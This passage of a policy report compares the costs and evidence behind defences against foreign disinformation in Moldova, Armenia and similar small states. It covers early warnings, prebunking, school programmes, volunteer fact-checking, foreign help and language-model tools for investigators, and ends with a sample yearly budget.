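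Myth Detector was still working in November 2026, when it analysed the fake videos of the activist Tornike Razmadze, but a foundation that has to give investigators its partners' names will find it harder to recruit new ones.

### Early warnings and prebunking

An early warning tells the public about a particular operation before it peaks. The Latvian defence ministry issued one two days after the drone crashes of March 2026. Moldova wants a permanent warning system, but the centre plans only to agree on a concept for one by the end of 2026, and admits in its plan that there are no formal rules on who alerts whom.

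The best-timed warning came from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Its fourth threat report, EEAS (2026), appeared in March and predicted that the networks used against Moldova would turn to Armenia, where they were already active. The report covers 540 incidents from 2025, involving 10,500 websites and social media channels, and one in four used AI. (The EEAS calls this a selective sample, and it attributes only 35 percent of the incidents to Russia or China.)

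The EEAS also argues that warning people is not enough. Its "deterrence playbook" calls for mapping the companies, intermediaries and service providers that an operation needs, then aiming sanctions, police work and platform rules at the weakest. This approach would have suited the fake Armenian news sites, which shared servers and a publishing tool, but it would do less against an X user who is paid $100 to post a video.

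Armenia's government prepared voters with education videos on television and social media, according to Sadek's *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation*. Nobody has published a test of the videos, and the election result doesn't show whether they worked. The same is true of Moldova, which IFES's *Moldova Lesson in Resilience* and GMF's *Lessons in Resilience* (2025) both present as a model. The GMF paper came out five days after Moldova's election.

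Prebunking teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it, rather than refuting individual stories. A short film might show how a staged "whistleblower" video works, so that viewers recognise the next one whatever it claims. In a trial published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran prebunking films as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, people who had seen a film were about 5 percent better at recognising a manipulation technique than people who had not. Each view cost about five US cents.

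The effect is small, but it was measured among ordinary users on a real platform, and few other defences have comparable evidence. The trial did not measure votes or what people remembered months later. Prebunking also suits some operations better than others. Viewers can learn to distrust a news site that nobody had heard of a month ago, but an InfoLeader who jokes about heating bills is a real person from the next village, so viewers have no visual trick to spot.

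### Schools

Moldova's plans for schools concentrate on teachers. The centre's plan for 2026 includes a guide to "national values", training for textbook authors, an event for mentors who teach in Russian, and a trial module at the teacher-training university in Chișinău. The University of Tartu in Estonia was to help train university staff. The centre gives no separate budget for this work, and it lists relying too heavily on outside partners for education as a risk.

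Teaching national values is different from teaching pupils to check sources, and pupils from families that vote for the Patriotic Bloc may see it as government propaganda. Ukraine has a better model. In 2018 the American nonprofit IREX added exercises on judging information to ordinary eighth- and ninth-grade subjects at about 50 schools, and afterwards those pupils were 18 percent better than a comparison group at identifying false stories. IREX evaluated its own programme, which the British and American embassies funded. Even a good course will do little for the next election, because most of the pupils can't vote yet.

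### Volunteers

Since 2014, Lithuanian volunteers known as "elves" have reported fake accounts and answered pro-Kremlin trolls in comment sections. They cost the state nothing, but many stay anonymous for their own safety, so it is hard to tell how many are active or what they achieve.

Cofacts, Taiwan's best-known volunteer project, leaves better records. It runs a chatbot on LINE, the country's main messaging app. When a user forwards a suspicious message, the bot replies at once if volunteers have already checked it, and otherwise adds it to a public list for checking. In a 2023 comparison with professional Taiwanese fact-checkers, Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman found the volunteers about as accurate and usually faster.

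Cofacts can also collect messages from private chats, which researchers who study public posts miss. The first sign of a campaign in family chat groups may be fifty people forwarding the same text to the bot.

### Help from abroad

Small states can get much of what they can't afford from partners. Sadek reports that a team of EU experts worked on cyber threats in Yerevan before the June vote, at the Armenian foreign ministry's request. In Moldova, the EU has a longer-term presence through its Partnership Mission, which supplied the centre's information system. The EEAS also opened a "situational awareness hub" in 2025 to turn its analysis into faster responses.

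The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism monitored Moldova's September 2025 election in consultation with the Moldovan government, and several foreign ministries shared the work. Voters got little direct benefit because the published report runs to October, after the vote. Before the election, the monitoring would have been useful mainly to officials.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which its member states fund, publishes research that anyone can read, though it sends no election monitors to Moldova or Armenia. Its €500 test of fake engagement, for example, produced prices that others can use to judge whether a campaign's engagement figures are real. Few small states would assign a researcher to such work for months.

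The American withdrawal exposed one large weakness of relying on outside help. The provider decides when it ends, and an election in Chișinău does not affect that decision.

### What AI saves the defenders

Investigators can use language models to read languages they don't know, just as operators use them to write in those languages. OpenMinds' study of Moldovan Telegram channels covered 62,229 bot comments. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 173 hours, more than a working month, to read them once. A language model can translate and sort them in an afternoon for between a few euros and a few hundred, depending on the model. A team without a Gagauz or Armenian speaker can at least identify which comments to send to a translator.

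The saving is larger when comparing articles. The fake Armenian sites published 37,370 articles, which make about 698 million possible pairs. A suitable model converts each article once into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists is then simple arithmetic, and a laptop can compare all the pairs in minutes. Because the lists don't depend on particular words, an Armenian article and its Russian source get similar ones. DFRLab used this kind of model to look for uncredited copying in Armenian media. Counting shared words would have missed most of the translated text.

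Someone who reads Armenian still has to decide whether one newspaper copied another or both covered the same speech. The cheaper and open models that did worse in Russian in the Estonian test would be a poor choice for a ministry that wants Russian channels summarised.

AI also can't give investigators the data they need. They must have the platform's permission to collect posts in bulk, while operators need only a login to post. The centre lists new restrictions on that access among the external risks in its plan. AI has therefore probably helped the operators more so far, even though the tools cost both sides about the same.

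### The measures side by side

| Measure | Yearly cost | Strength of evidence | Dependence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring centre | About €375,000 in Moldova in 2025, plus €103,000 in gifts; roughly €6.5 million in France | Good that it gets content removed, none on voters | Medium: donors and platforms |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | No published total | Good in experiments, weak on reach | High: foreign grants, platform data |
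| Early warnings | Mostly staff time | Weak | Low |
| Prebunking | About 5 US cents a view | Moderate: a small effect in a real setting | Medium: a platform has to sell the advertising |
| Media education in schools | No published figure for Moldova | Moderate, from one regional trial; slow | Medium: foreign trainers |
| Local and minority-language media | Over €2 million from one donor to 20 Moldovan partners | Indirect | Very high: foreign grants |
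| Volunteers | Almost nothing | Good on accuracy in Taiwan, none for Lithuania | Low |

### A budget for 2.5 million people

The budget below covers all of these defences in an ordinary year for a state of about Moldova's size and wage level. It uses real prices where they exist. The team sizes, researchers' pay, school costs and last two rows are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
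| Monitoring and warning unit | 20 people at €28,500, the average pay reported for Moldova's centre, plus a quarter for running costs | €710,000 |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | Three independent teams of six, at €25,000 a person | €450,000 |
| Local and minority-language media | 20 outlets at €100,000, the average award in 2025 | €2,000,000 |
| Prebunking films | Three views each for 1.5 million people at 5 cents, plus €50,000 to make them in two languages | €275,000 |
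| Schools | Training for 2,500 teachers at €100 each, plus €50,000 for materials | €300,000 |
| Volunteers | One coordinator and a server | €40,000 |
| AI models, data and storage | Commercial prices | €60,000 |
| **Total** | | **€3,835,000** |

This comes to about €1.50 per resident, or roughly a hundredth of what Vițu thinks Russia spent in 2025. It is also about seven times the $600,000 a year that a Rybar user proposed to charge for a single campaign, though it pays for defences against all such campaigns.

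Media support is more than half of the total. It is also the item a government should be most reluctant to fund itself, because a newsroom that depends on state grants will hesitate to investigate the state. If foreign donors paid for the media, the researchers and the volunteers, they would cover about €2.5 million and the state about €1.35 million. The state could afford that share, but the defence would lose nearly two thirds of its funding if the donors left.

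The other figures matter less. Advertising may be much cheaper than assumed, because the Riga centre's test bought views for less than a tenth of a cent each. But a view there could be much shorter than one on YouTube. Election years would cost more, mainly for overtime and extra films.

A state with only €1 million should probably keep the three research teams, a monitoring unit of ten, the volunteers and the AI tools, which together cost about €905,000. That would leave enough for a few films before a vote, but nothing for schools or newsrooms. The state would also lose the reporters best placed to find another case like InfoLeaders.
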